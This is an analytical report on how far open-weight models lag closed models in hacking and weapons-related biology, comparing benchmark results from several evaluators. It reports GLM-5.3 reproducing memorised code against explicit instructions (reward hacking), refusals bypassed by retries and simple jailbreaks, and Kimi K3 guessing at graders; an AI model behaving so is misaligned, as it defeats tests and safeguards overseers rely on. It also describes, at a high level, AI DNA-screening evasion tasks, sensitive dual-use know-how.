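This arithmetic explains why long attacks produce larger score gaps, but it doesn't by itself explain a longer lag. If narrow tasks and long attacks depended on the same ability, a model that equalled Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks would also equal it on long attacks. GLM-5.2 seemed to equal Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks but fell behind it on the range.

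GLM-5.2 may be slightly worse than Opus 4.6 on single tasks too, but by too little to show up in a test of 70 narrow tasks. CAISI's puzzle results suggest this, since GLM-5.2 solved 39% of the puzzles and Opus 4.6 had solved 46% in CAISI's earlier assessment. If so, the range detects small differences better than the narrow tasks do, and the four-month estimate is too short even for single tasks.

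GLM-5.2 may also lack an ability that short tasks don't test, such as keeping to a plan over thousands of actions. AISI notes that the range can't distinguish this from a missing technical skill at one step. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, provides some evidence for the first explanation. GLM-5.2 often completed the opening stage of Irregular's long attacks but never solved one. Kimi K3 did better, which Irregular attributes to it keeping track of what it had already gained, reading the output of its tools correctly and recovering from failed approaches. On a harder set of tasks, Kimi K3 made progress but had no confirmed successes.

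Both explanations are probably partly right. Either way, the longer lag on ranges is more relevant to a serious attack, because an attacker has to complete every step.

### Token limits and weak elicitation

A model can also trail in a test because the testers didn't get its best performance. AISI did no special tuning for the open-weight models and says it probably underestimated them slightly. It also didn't run them through their developers' own services, and other hosts can lower a model's scores.

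CAISI was more careful about hosting. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, one in science and one in mathematics. Those checks rule out a badly installed model, but they don't show that CAISI's hacking set-up suited it. In a hacking test, a separate program passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. CAISI used a standard program, and a model might do better with one built for it.

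The computing budget can matter more than the choice of model. Lyptus Research measures hacking ability by time horizon, which is roughly how long a human would need for the tasks a model can manage. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus also found that the best horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that pace, the gain from using five times as many tokens equals about ten months of progress.

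Lyptus estimated that open-weight models also trail by 5.7 months, or one doubling, so on its 291 tasks the best open-weight model could handle work about half as long as the best closed model could. If open-weight models gain as much from extra tokens as GPT-5.3 Codex did, an attacker could more than make up the difference by letting the model run longer.

To check whether its token limit affected the result on narrow tasks, AISI ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models, so the four- and five-month lags don't seem to depend on the token limit.

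AISI has published no such check for the range, where the limit of 100 million tokens is harder to interpret. A model normally rereads its record of earlier commands and results before each new action, and this probably uses most of the tokens. By AISI's figures, a full run of Opus cost about 85 cents per million tokens, far less than Anthropic charges for text that Opus writes or reads for the first time. A model that writes long notes to itself has more to reread, so it can take fewer actions within the limit. CAISI reduces this problem in its puzzle tests by counting each reread token as 2% of a newly written one.

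So a smaller token budget could explain part of Kimi K3's deficit. It is a less convincing explanation for GLM-5.2, which stopped making progress at step 11, because a model that was only short of tokens should still have been advancing when they ran out.

### What an attempt costs

Token limits don't account for price, which matters to attackers, and open-weight models are much cheaper. AISI compared costs using developers' advertised prices.

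| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run on the range | Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| The same run | Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 |
| One narrow task that both models always solve | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One narrow task that both models always solve | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 |

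One Opus run costs as much as 71 runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Extra runs help only if each one has some chance of success, so they don't help a model that always gets stuck at the same step. A model that completes the attack in one run out of ten, as Kimi K3 did, has a 65% chance of completing it at least once in ten independent runs. In a defended network, however, each failed attempt may alert the defenders.

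Cheap repeated attempts help an attacker more with work that can be done in private, such as searching a copy of a program for flaws. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some narrow tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, AISI got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro on different tests

DeepSeek V4 Pro has been through enough hacking tests to show how much the answer depends on the task.

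| Test | Result for DeepSeek V4 Pro | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's narrow tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| "The Last Ones" | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (CAISI's estimate), against 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 | More than 2 months |
| Lebovic's ten break-in scenarios | Weaker than GLM-5.1, another open-weight model | No closed model to compare |
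| Vals AI's CyberBench (August version of V4 Pro) | 72.9%, against 73.0% for OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Almost none |

The near-tie on CyberBench is the weakest evidence of the five, and we can infer little from it about the lag. On the leaderboard of Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, the models in places 10 to 22 score within about three points of one another, and open-weight and closed models alternate. Claude Fable 5.1 is in 22nd place, below the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. Either the benchmark no longer separates strong models, or something other than ability, perhaps a safeguard that blocked some tasks, lowered Fable's score.

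CyberGym, a benchmark in which models have to trigger known flaws in software, has a similar problem. Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% for its newer model, GLM-5.3, slightly above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Epoch AI suspects that the best models have essentially reached the highest score possible on CyberGym. If so, new models can appear to have caught up even when they are still behind.

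In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, Lebovic (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker than GLM-5.1 when each worked alone, but it approached the scenarios differently, and the two together could do more than either alone. Because an attacker can download both, tests of one model at a time may underestimate what freely available models can do, although users of closed models can combine them as well.

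If we had to choose single figures, we would say V4 Pro trails closed models by seven months or more on complete attacks and by five months on individual skills. CAISI estimates its general lag at eight months, which is closer to the figure for complete attacks.

### Epoch's Cyber ECI

Epoch AI has tried to combine these scattered results into one number, the Cyber ECI. It adapts the method behind Epoch AI's general index and applies it only to hacking benchmarks. The first version, from June, used about fifteen benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

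Most of the benchmarks in the index test whether a model can exploit a weakness. AISI's capture-the-flag tasks count as four benchmarks, one for each level of difficulty. The index also includes ExploitBench, the larger ExploitGym, which tests models on 898 flaws, and a test based on 405 "smart contracts", programs that hold cryptocurrency. Long attacks are covered by AISI's ranges, 15 ranges that OpenAI built for its own use, and a benchmark from Irregular. Only one benchmark, from Microsoft, is explicitly about defence.

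Epoch had to make several judgements to put these results on one scale. It took many scores from published charts and from the reports developers release with their models. Some scores count a model's first attempt, and others count the best of 8 or more. Some tasks are also impossible. ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70% of its flaws allow an attacker to run code at all, so Epoch treats 65% as a perfect score. Epoch found that the exact ceiling made little difference as long as it was 50% or higher.

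*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) used the index to estimate the lag. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that it could build complete exploits without human help. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores behind the estimate.

| Model | Released | Cyber ECI |
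|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, to selected partners | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | By October 2026 | 171 |

GLM-5.3 performs between the closed models released in March and April. Epoch estimated a lag of six to seven months by counting back from October, whereas AISI counts only up to the day an open-weight model comes out. The two methods give quite different lags here because GLM-5.3 had been out for seven weeks when Epoch published its estimate.

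| Where the count starts | Lag when Z.ai released the weights (August 28) | Lag when Epoch published (October 16) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, early March | 5.8 months | 7.4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 7 | 4.7 months | 6.3 months |

Counted as AISI counts, Epoch's scores therefore imply a lag of about five to six months, in the middle of AISI's range.

The figure of six to seven months is less precise than it looks. It reflects which closed models GLM-5.3 falls between, and leaves out the considerable uncertainty in the scores. In June, Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It put GPT-5.5 three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. The lag for GLM-5.3 could easily be off by two months in either direction.

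Open-weight models may be particularly hard to score accurately. Outsiders can't test GLM-5.3 on OpenAI's internal ranges, so its score has to come from public benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart warn that some models' scores come from only a few tests. If GLM-5.3 is weaker on long attacks than on short tasks, as GLM-5.2 was, an index with few long-attack results for it would understate its lag.

### Newer tests of long attacks

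Two tests from autumn 2026 suggest that open-weight models have improved at long attacks, but the results differ on how far behind they still are. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It still trailed the leading models.

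In November, Vals AI published results from tests on two simulated company networks. In one, the model had to break in through a public website. In the other, it had to take over one company's network to get into a second. The results below come from K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026), a Russian-language news report that doesn't specify which DeepSeek model Vals tested.

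| Model | Average share of tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Daybreak (OpenAI, restricted to trusted partners) | 81% |
| DeepSeek | 73% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 63.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 20% |

DeepSeek came within eight points of a closed model that OpenAI specialised for security work and most people can't use. An attack cost $2 to $3 in tokens with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol.

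The scoring probably explains some of the disagreement. Vals gave credit for each task completed along the way, whereas Irregular's count of three in 13 includes only attacks that GLM-5.3 completed. In the summer, Kimi K3 got more than halfway through "The Last Ones" on average but finished only once in ten runs, so it looked much better with partial credit. Two networks are also a small sample, and open-weight models vary so much that the result depends on which one a tester includes.

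The improvement from Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro is easier to interpret because both were given the same test. K3 completed 38% of the tasks, and K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released about three months later, completed 63%, even though Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the newer model's training.

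## How long did Mythos-level exploit building take to reach an open-weight model?

It took a little under five months. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first AI model that could build sophisticated software exploits from start to finish by itself. On August 28, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which can also build complete exploits but is probably somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview. The lag ranges from about four to about six months, depending on the dates used.

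An index such as the Cyber ECI averages over many hacking skills, so it can't show when models acquired any one of them, though a single skill is easier to date than overall hacking ability.

### What was new in Mythos Preview

After finding a flaw in a program, an attacker has to turn it into some limited control over the program. The attacker usually has to combine several of these partial successes, because browsers and operating systems have layers of protection that a single flaw rarely defeats. Experienced specialists have traditionally done this work.

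In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call Mythos Preview's exploit building a step-change over earlier models. They were most worried that, in Anthropic's internal tests, the model could both get partial control from a flaw and assemble the pieces into a complete attack.

Anthropic's tests on the Firefox browser suggest how large the jump was. Claude Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, but in several hundred informal attempts it turned them into working exploits only twice. Mythos Preview made 250 attempts on 50 of these flaws and produced 181 working exploits. The test left out the sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer, so these exploits could not have taken over a real user's machine on their own.

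Mythos Preview could defeat such barriers in at least some cases. Anthropic describes a browser exploit in which the model combined four flaws and got past the sandboxes. It also reports that engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. This is some evidence that the model helps people who couldn't build an exploit themselves, though engineers at an AI company know far more about software than most people.

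Anthropic gave selected defenders access to the model through Project Glasswing instead of putting it on sale, as Chmura (2026) describes in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. Cheng and colleagues say that the model's skill at building exploits was one of the main reasons Anthropic restricted access. Anthropic expected other developers' models to gain the same ability and wanted defenders to have a head start. Chmura expected the model to shorten the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation, which is dangerous for organisations that are slow to install patches.

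OpenAI released a model with the same ability, GPT-5.5, later in April. The Decoder reports that it was the only model tested on ExploitBench, besides Mythos Preview, to reach the highest level, at which the attacker can run any code. Mythos Preview scored much higher, but its runs cost about $300 each, compared with about $25 for GPT-5.5. Ordinary customers could buy access to GPT-5.5, though filters blocked many hacking requests.

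### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday, August 14. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Until then, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said they knew of no Chinese developer that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

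Z.ai released the weights on schedule. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that the license is MIT, which lets anyone use, modify and resell the model. It contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights, so the delay mainly gave Z.ai's partners two weeks to test the model.

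Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only eight weeks after releasing GLM-5.2. Both models have the same base, and according to Z.ai's page for GLM-5.3, all the improvement came from post-training, the later stage in which developers train a finished base model on particular kinds of work. Z.ai said that hacking ability grew faster than it had expected during this stage, although Axios reports that the company specifically had the model practise finding flaws. Z.ai may have been surprised by how much this practice also helped the model exploit flaws, since the largest gains were in the later stages of building an exploit.

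### How close GLM-5.3 comes to Mythos Preview

The most direct comparison is an analysis Anthropic published on September 29. In its tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to AsiaOne. Even with 1,000 attempts per model, chance alone would produce a gap of two points or more between two equally good models nearly one time in five.

The difference is smaller still for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 72% of the time with GLM-5.3 and 78% with Mythos. Real flaws vary in difficulty, so repeated attempts would probably help less than this with either model.

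GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above the 83.1% that *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports for Mythos Preview. But CyberGym may be too easy to separate the best models, and it tests only whether a model can trigger a flaw. Mythos Preview was unusual for its ability at the next step, turning flaws into exploits.

GLM-5.3 probably falls short of Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which covers the later part. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% in early July and 24% later that month, so doubling would put GLM-5.3 between 43% and 48%. CAISI measured GPT-5.5 at 41% and Mythos Preview at 57%. This estimate is rough, because "more than doubled" could include the increase of about two and a half times that GLM-5.3 would have needed to match Mythos Preview.

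Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency, tested how well GLM-5.3 develops exploit code. It also found more than twice the ability of the previous model, in results published on October 30, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

CAISI published its assessment on September 17 and called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. It estimated that the model was around four months behind leading US systems, AsiaOne reports. Four months before the release of the weights was late April, shortly after Mythos Preview and around the time of GPT-5.5. CAISI's earlier estimates combined several kinds of hacking task. If this one did too, it covers hacking ability in general, and the lag in exploit building could be longer or shorter.

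GLM-5.3 also scores slightly below both April models on the Cyber ECI. Together, the results suggest that GLM-5.3 is about as good as GPT-5.5 at building exploits and close to Mythos Preview, with the remaining difference mostly in the hardest stages.

### Z.ai's claim about Mythos 5

Z.ai itself made a stronger claim, that GLM-5.3 rivals Claude Mythos 5, a later and more capable model than Mythos Preview. If that were true of exploit building, the lag would have almost disappeared.

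The outside tests don't support Z.ai's claim of near-parity in exploit building. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, the best US models averaged 76% on ExploitBench, over three times GLM-5.2's score. Z.ai said its new model had "more than doubled" its predecessor's results, and would probably have said "tripled" if it had. CAISI's four-month estimate, made a month after the announcement, is also hard to reconcile with near-parity. Z.ai's claim is more plausible for finding flaws, since its model scored slightly higher than Claude Fable 5 on CyberGym.

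### Which of Anthropic's findings others confirm

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has reasons to present GLM-5.3 as both capable and dangerous. A rival's quick rise to Mythos Preview's level helps justify Anthropic's decision to give defenders early access, and weak safeguards on a rival's model make Anthropic's own look better. But a company doesn't usually gain by announcing that a free product nearly equals one of its own, even if it has since built better models.

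Three outside evaluations support the finding that GLM-5.3 is a large advance for open-weight models. CAISI ranked it first among open-weight models, Irregular recorded its best result for an open-weight model, and the Japanese institute measured a similar improvement. The 12% and 14% success rates come from Anthropic's own test. CAISI's estimate is compatible with them, but it doesn't show that the two models are within two points of each other.

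Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Irregular's tests support the finding about GLM-5.3, which refused none of the offensive tasks it was given. They don't show how well Claude's safeguards work, and a company's tests of its own safeguards are weaker evidence than tests by outsiders.

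### CyScenarioBench

Irregular's CyScenarioBench can be used to date a second ability, carrying out an attack with many connected stages. In scenarios that draw on real incidents, a model has to choose a route through a simulated network, complete steps that depend on one another, and recover when an approach fails. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3, which used the officially released weights.

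Open-weight models improved quickly on this benchmark in the summer of 2026.

| Open-weight model | Released | Result on CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June | Often completed an early stage, but no full scenario |
| Kimi K3 | July | First verified success by an open-weight model |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once |

In the three scenarios it completed, GLM-5.3 moved from one compromised application to protected internal services and coordinated its work across several machines. It also wrote its own tools and repaired them when they failed.

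Closed models are still far ahead. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment by Irregular. The scenarios were not identical, so the two results give only a rough idea of the gap. A scenario also counted as complete after one success, which favours whichever model had more attempts.

The dates of first success are easier to compare. Irregular says that every publicly evaluated model scored 0% at the end of 2025 and that closed models began to complete scenarios in early 2026. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights by July 27. If "early 2026" means January to March, the lag was between four and seven months.

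The lag may have been slightly longer. Pogorelec writes that GLM-5.3's results followed a progression that Irregular had seen in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on December 11, 2025. If GPT-5.2 was the first model able to complete a scenario, the lag was 7.5 months. This would fit the zero scores at the end of 2025 if Irregular didn't test GPT-5.2, or didn't publish its results, until 2026.

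A first success shows that the ability exists, but a model can achieve it with one lucky run. Kimi K3 was probably much less reliable than the closed models of July. Irregular suggests that the gap to the frontier may be shrinking on some long tasks, while the best closed models keep a clear advantage on the hardest ones.

### Remembered code and broken instructions

Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer. The test's rules did not forbid this. Sometimes the remembered code gave an early clue, and sometimes it only supported what the model had already found.

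In a separate test, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory anyway, word for word, and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular calls this reward hacking, which means getting the result a test rewards while breaking the rules that make it meaningful.

If a model has memorized the original program, it can find a planted flaw by comparing the original with the altered version. This doesn't work for an undiscovered flaw in real software, because the published code the model memorized already contains the flaw. GLM-5.3's scores on planted flaws therefore probably overstate how well it would find new ones.

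We can't tell whether this changes the lag, because Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too. It would make the lag look too short only if open-weight models used remembered code more than closed models do. The finding also matters less for exploit building, where the model often starts with the flaw's location.

### Counting the months

Most of the disagreement about the lag in exploit building comes from choosing different events to count from and to.

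| Counted from | Counted to | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement of Mythos Preview (April 7) | Announcement of GLM-5.3 (August 14) | 4.2 months |
| Announcement of Mythos Preview (April 7) | Release of GLM-5.3's weights (August 28) | 4.7 months |
| Release of GPT-5.5 (later in April) | Release of GLM-5.3's weights (August 28) | Just over 4 months |
| Release of GPT-5.4 (early March), which GLM-5.3 beats on the Cyber ECI | Release of GLM-5.3's weights (August 28) | 5.8 months |

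The first two rows differ because Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks. The relevant date for misuse is August 28.

The third row starts when a model with some of this ability became widely available. This is the fairest comparison for measuring how long ordinary users of open-weight models waited for an ability that paying customers of closed models already had. It is less useful for estimating how long safeguards held the ability back, because GPT-5.5's customers could use the model only through OpenAI's filters. GLM-5.3 was the first model with this ability that anyone could run without a provider's control.

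The lag in the fourth row is based on matched scores, and it is longer because GLM-5.3 hasn't quite equalled the April models on the index. If the standard is full equality with Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 did not end the lag.

The end date is fairly certain, because even Kimi K3 built no complete exploit when UK AISI / CAISI tested it in July. The start date is less certain, because Anthropic was testing Mythos Preview internally before it announced the model, so the ability existed before April 7.

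The 4.7-month figure is the most useful for planning defences because it measures the time from the first public warning to the day anyone could download a model with a similar ability. On that day, defenders did not yet know exactly how capable the model was. CAISI published its assessment 20 days after the weights came out, Anthropic published after 32 days, and the Irregular and Japanese results followed after about two months.

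## How far behind are they on virology and other weapons-related science?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many months open-weight models trail closed models in biology. Judging from the available scores, the lag could be anywhere from about two months to more than eight, and six months is a reasonable guess. That guess is much less certain than the estimates for hacking, because evaluators have rarely given open-weight and closed models the same biology test under the same conditions.

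### The Virology Capabilities Test

The most relevant public test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), built by SecureBio, a biosecurity research group. It has 322 questions about practical work in a virology laboratory, such as isolating viruses, altering their genes and growing tissue. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and the test-taker must work out what went wrong or what to do next. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks scores on the test, the questions cover knowledge that is hard to find through a web search, and other experts reviewed them. SecureBio left out openly hazardous material. A high score means a model could help someone whose virology experiment has failed, help that is useful for both vaccine research and weapons.

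Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, consider the VCT much more informative about weapons risk than the other common biology tests. In one of those tests, for example, models have to spot artificial errors inserted into published laboratory protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

Each question lists four to ten statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for selecting every correct statement and no wrong one. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% of the time with ten. This scoring rule also turns small differences in knowledge into large differences in score. If a test-taker judges each statement correctly with probability q, independently of the others, they get a six-statement question right with probability q⁶. A score of 22% on such questions then means judging about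 78% of statements correctly, and a score of 52% means about 90%.

Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own sub-areas. Closed models passed that score by the end of 2024. The first three scores below come from TakeOverBench, and the last comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

| Closed model | Date | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | December 2024 | 35% |
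| OpenAI's o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | About 54% |

GPT-5.5 did better than every expert who took the test. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before.

Many open-weight models can't process images, so they can be tested only on questions without them. In the second version of the VCT, from July 2026, that leaves 107 of 279 questions. Experts scored 21.1% on these, so for people the text questions are about as hard as the whole test. For models, they are probably easier than the questions with images. If so, comparing an open-weight model's text-only score with a closed model's score on the full test makes the open-weight model look too good.

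### Open-weight models on SecureBio's tests

The largest published set of open-weight scores is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) from Reflection, a company that develops open-weight models. The report compares Reflection's first model, Beam, with 12 other open-weight models on the VCT's text questions and three other SecureBio tests.

The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has 100 questions in the style of the VCT, about influenza viruses, coronaviruses, poxviruses and other pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions about routine molecular biology techniques. World-Class Biology has 96 questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, and the model must write its answer instead of choosing from a list.

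SecureBio gave the same four tests to a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with the provider's biology filters switched off. For the last three tests, the score in the expert column is higher than a typical expert's.

| Test | Experts | Best open-weight model | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 21% (text), 22% (full) | GLM-5.2, 56.4% (text only) | 52.0% (full test) |
| Human pathogens | 31% | Beam, 61.0% | 64.7% |
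| Molecular biology | 33% | Kimi K3, 59.3% | 56.2% |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | Kimi K3, 47.9% | 53.2% |

Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.5 on molecular biology about three months after GPT-5.5 came out. If both scores are sound, the lag in everyday laboratory knowledge was at most about three months.

The lag in rare expert knowledge looks much longer. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 56.2% on the World-Class Biology questions it was willing to answer. Kimi K3 came out more than seven months later and scored eight points lower, and none of the other 12 models in Reflection's comparison did better. Reflection didn't include Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in general ability at the time, so the lag may have shortened since.

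The human pathogens test is the closest of the four to weapons work, but it is the least useful for measuring the lag. GPT-5.5 leads by less than four points. On a 100-question test, a score near 60% has a standard error of about five points, so a different set of questions could easily have changed the order. Part of this error cancels when two models answer the same questions, but these two may not have, because SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April and Reflection used a version of the test from July.

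Reflection's results have other weaknesses. It limited each model to about 65,000 tokens per answer and gave no credit for answers that hit the limit, which hurts models that reason at length. Three open-weight models marked the World-Class Biology answers, including Kimi K2.6, the predecessor of the model that came first. Reflection also has an interest in similar models scoring well, because it argues that their availability means releasing Beam adds little risk. The other three tests leave little room for bias in marking, because a computer only checks whether the selected statements match the answer key.

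The results also show why AISI warns against assuming that open-weight models lag by the same amount in biology as in hacking. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out in August 2026, but it scored 37.5% on World-Class Biology, ten percentage points below the older Kimi K3.

### When models passed the experts

The published scores on these tests are too sparse to determine the lag between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to beat the experts.

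The closed model o1 scored 35% on the VCT in December 2024, 13 points above the expert average. An earlier model had probably passed that average first, because o1's margin was so large.

The oldest evidence for open-weight models concerns gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. All 13 models in Reflection's comparison, including gpt-oss-120b, beat the experts by at least 17 points on the human pathogens test and at least 10 points on the molecular biology test. Both tests are related to the VCT and marked in a similar way, so gpt-oss-120b very likely beat the experts on virology too. An earlier open-weight model may have done so first.

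The two dates are eight months apart, but closed and open-weight models may each have passed the experts earlier. If DeepSeek's R1 had already done so in January 2025, the lag could have been as short as a month. If a closed model passed them in mid-2024 and no open-weight model did before gpt-oss-120b, the lag was more than a year. We can be more confident that open-weight models have been above the expert level since 2025.

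### Laboratory design by AI agents

SecureBio's *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can do some of the computer work itself, as an agent that runs programs and checks its own results, whereas written questions test whether it can advise a person. The benchmark's three tasks correspond to steps toward obtaining a dangerous piece of DNA.

In Fragment Design, the agent divides a DNA sequence into short pieces that a commercial supplier could make and a laboratory could join together. In Screening Evasion, it tries to disguise a sequence from the software that suppliers use to check orders. In Liquid Handling Robot, it writes the program for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. To check that the robot task reflects real work, the researchers ran programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini on an actual robot. All three attempts produced the intended DNA, but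 only after the model corrected errors that a human assistant reported to it.

Each model tried each task ten times, with partial credit. The averages below leave out attempts that the model refused.

| | Fragment Design | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 33% | 22% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 96% | 39% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 100% | Refused | 90% |
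| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 94% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 91% | Refused | 73% |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight, January 2026) | 75% | 44% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5 (open-weight, February 2026) | 76% | 57% | 57% |

Both open-weight models beat the experts on every task, but the experts were at a disadvantage because they had to solve the tasks by writing code. Liu and colleagues point out that a biologist would normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated tool or by hand, and some of the experts lost marks for programming mistakes.

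On Fragment Design, Kimi K2.5 scored well below Claude Sonnet 4, which was eight months older. But Claude Opus 4, released on the same day as Sonnet 4, scored only 71% on the attempts it didn't refuse. So Kimi K2.5 either trailed by more than eight months or had already caught up, depending on which of the two Anthropic models we compare it with. The robot task is even noisier. Kimi K2.5 scored the same as GPT-5.4, released more than a month later, and both scores had standard errors of over ten points.

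Screening Evasion would be the most useful task for measuring a lag, because the models' scores are far apart, the standard errors are only one or two points, and no published protocol explains how to do the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21 points higher than the better open-weight model. But the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic refused every attempt, so the test didn't measure their ability, and the real gap may be larger.

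Newer open-weight models have caught up on the easiest of these tasks. GLM-5.2 passed every attempt at Reflection's stricter version of Fragment Design, which required meeting every criterion. Four months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had refused more than half the time but got a perfect score on its remaining attempts. On Screening Evasion, Kimi K3 led the open-weight models with 46%. Reflection used a panel of language models to grade this task, so these scores aren't comparable with those in the table.

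### Other evidence for a lag in biology

An independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5 reached a more worrying conclusion than ABC-Bench did. It found that the model's dual-use abilities, which serve both legitimate research and weapons work, were similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. These closed models were only about two months old when Moonshot released Kimi K2.5. But "similar" is a loose standard, and models can look similar on a test that is too easy for all of them.

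Tests of ordinary biological research suggest a lag in the middle of the range. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that Kimi K3 performed close to the level of Claude Opus 4.6, a model almost six months older, on nearly all of its tests in drug development and the analysis of large biological datasets. Moonshot advertised Kimi K3 as level with much newer closed models on coding tests, so it was further behind in biology than in coding. LatchBio also found that Kimi K3 spent a lot of its reasoning guessing what a grader would want, even when there was no grader. If this habit comes from training on similar tests, Kimi K3's scores may overstate how useful it would be to a scientist.

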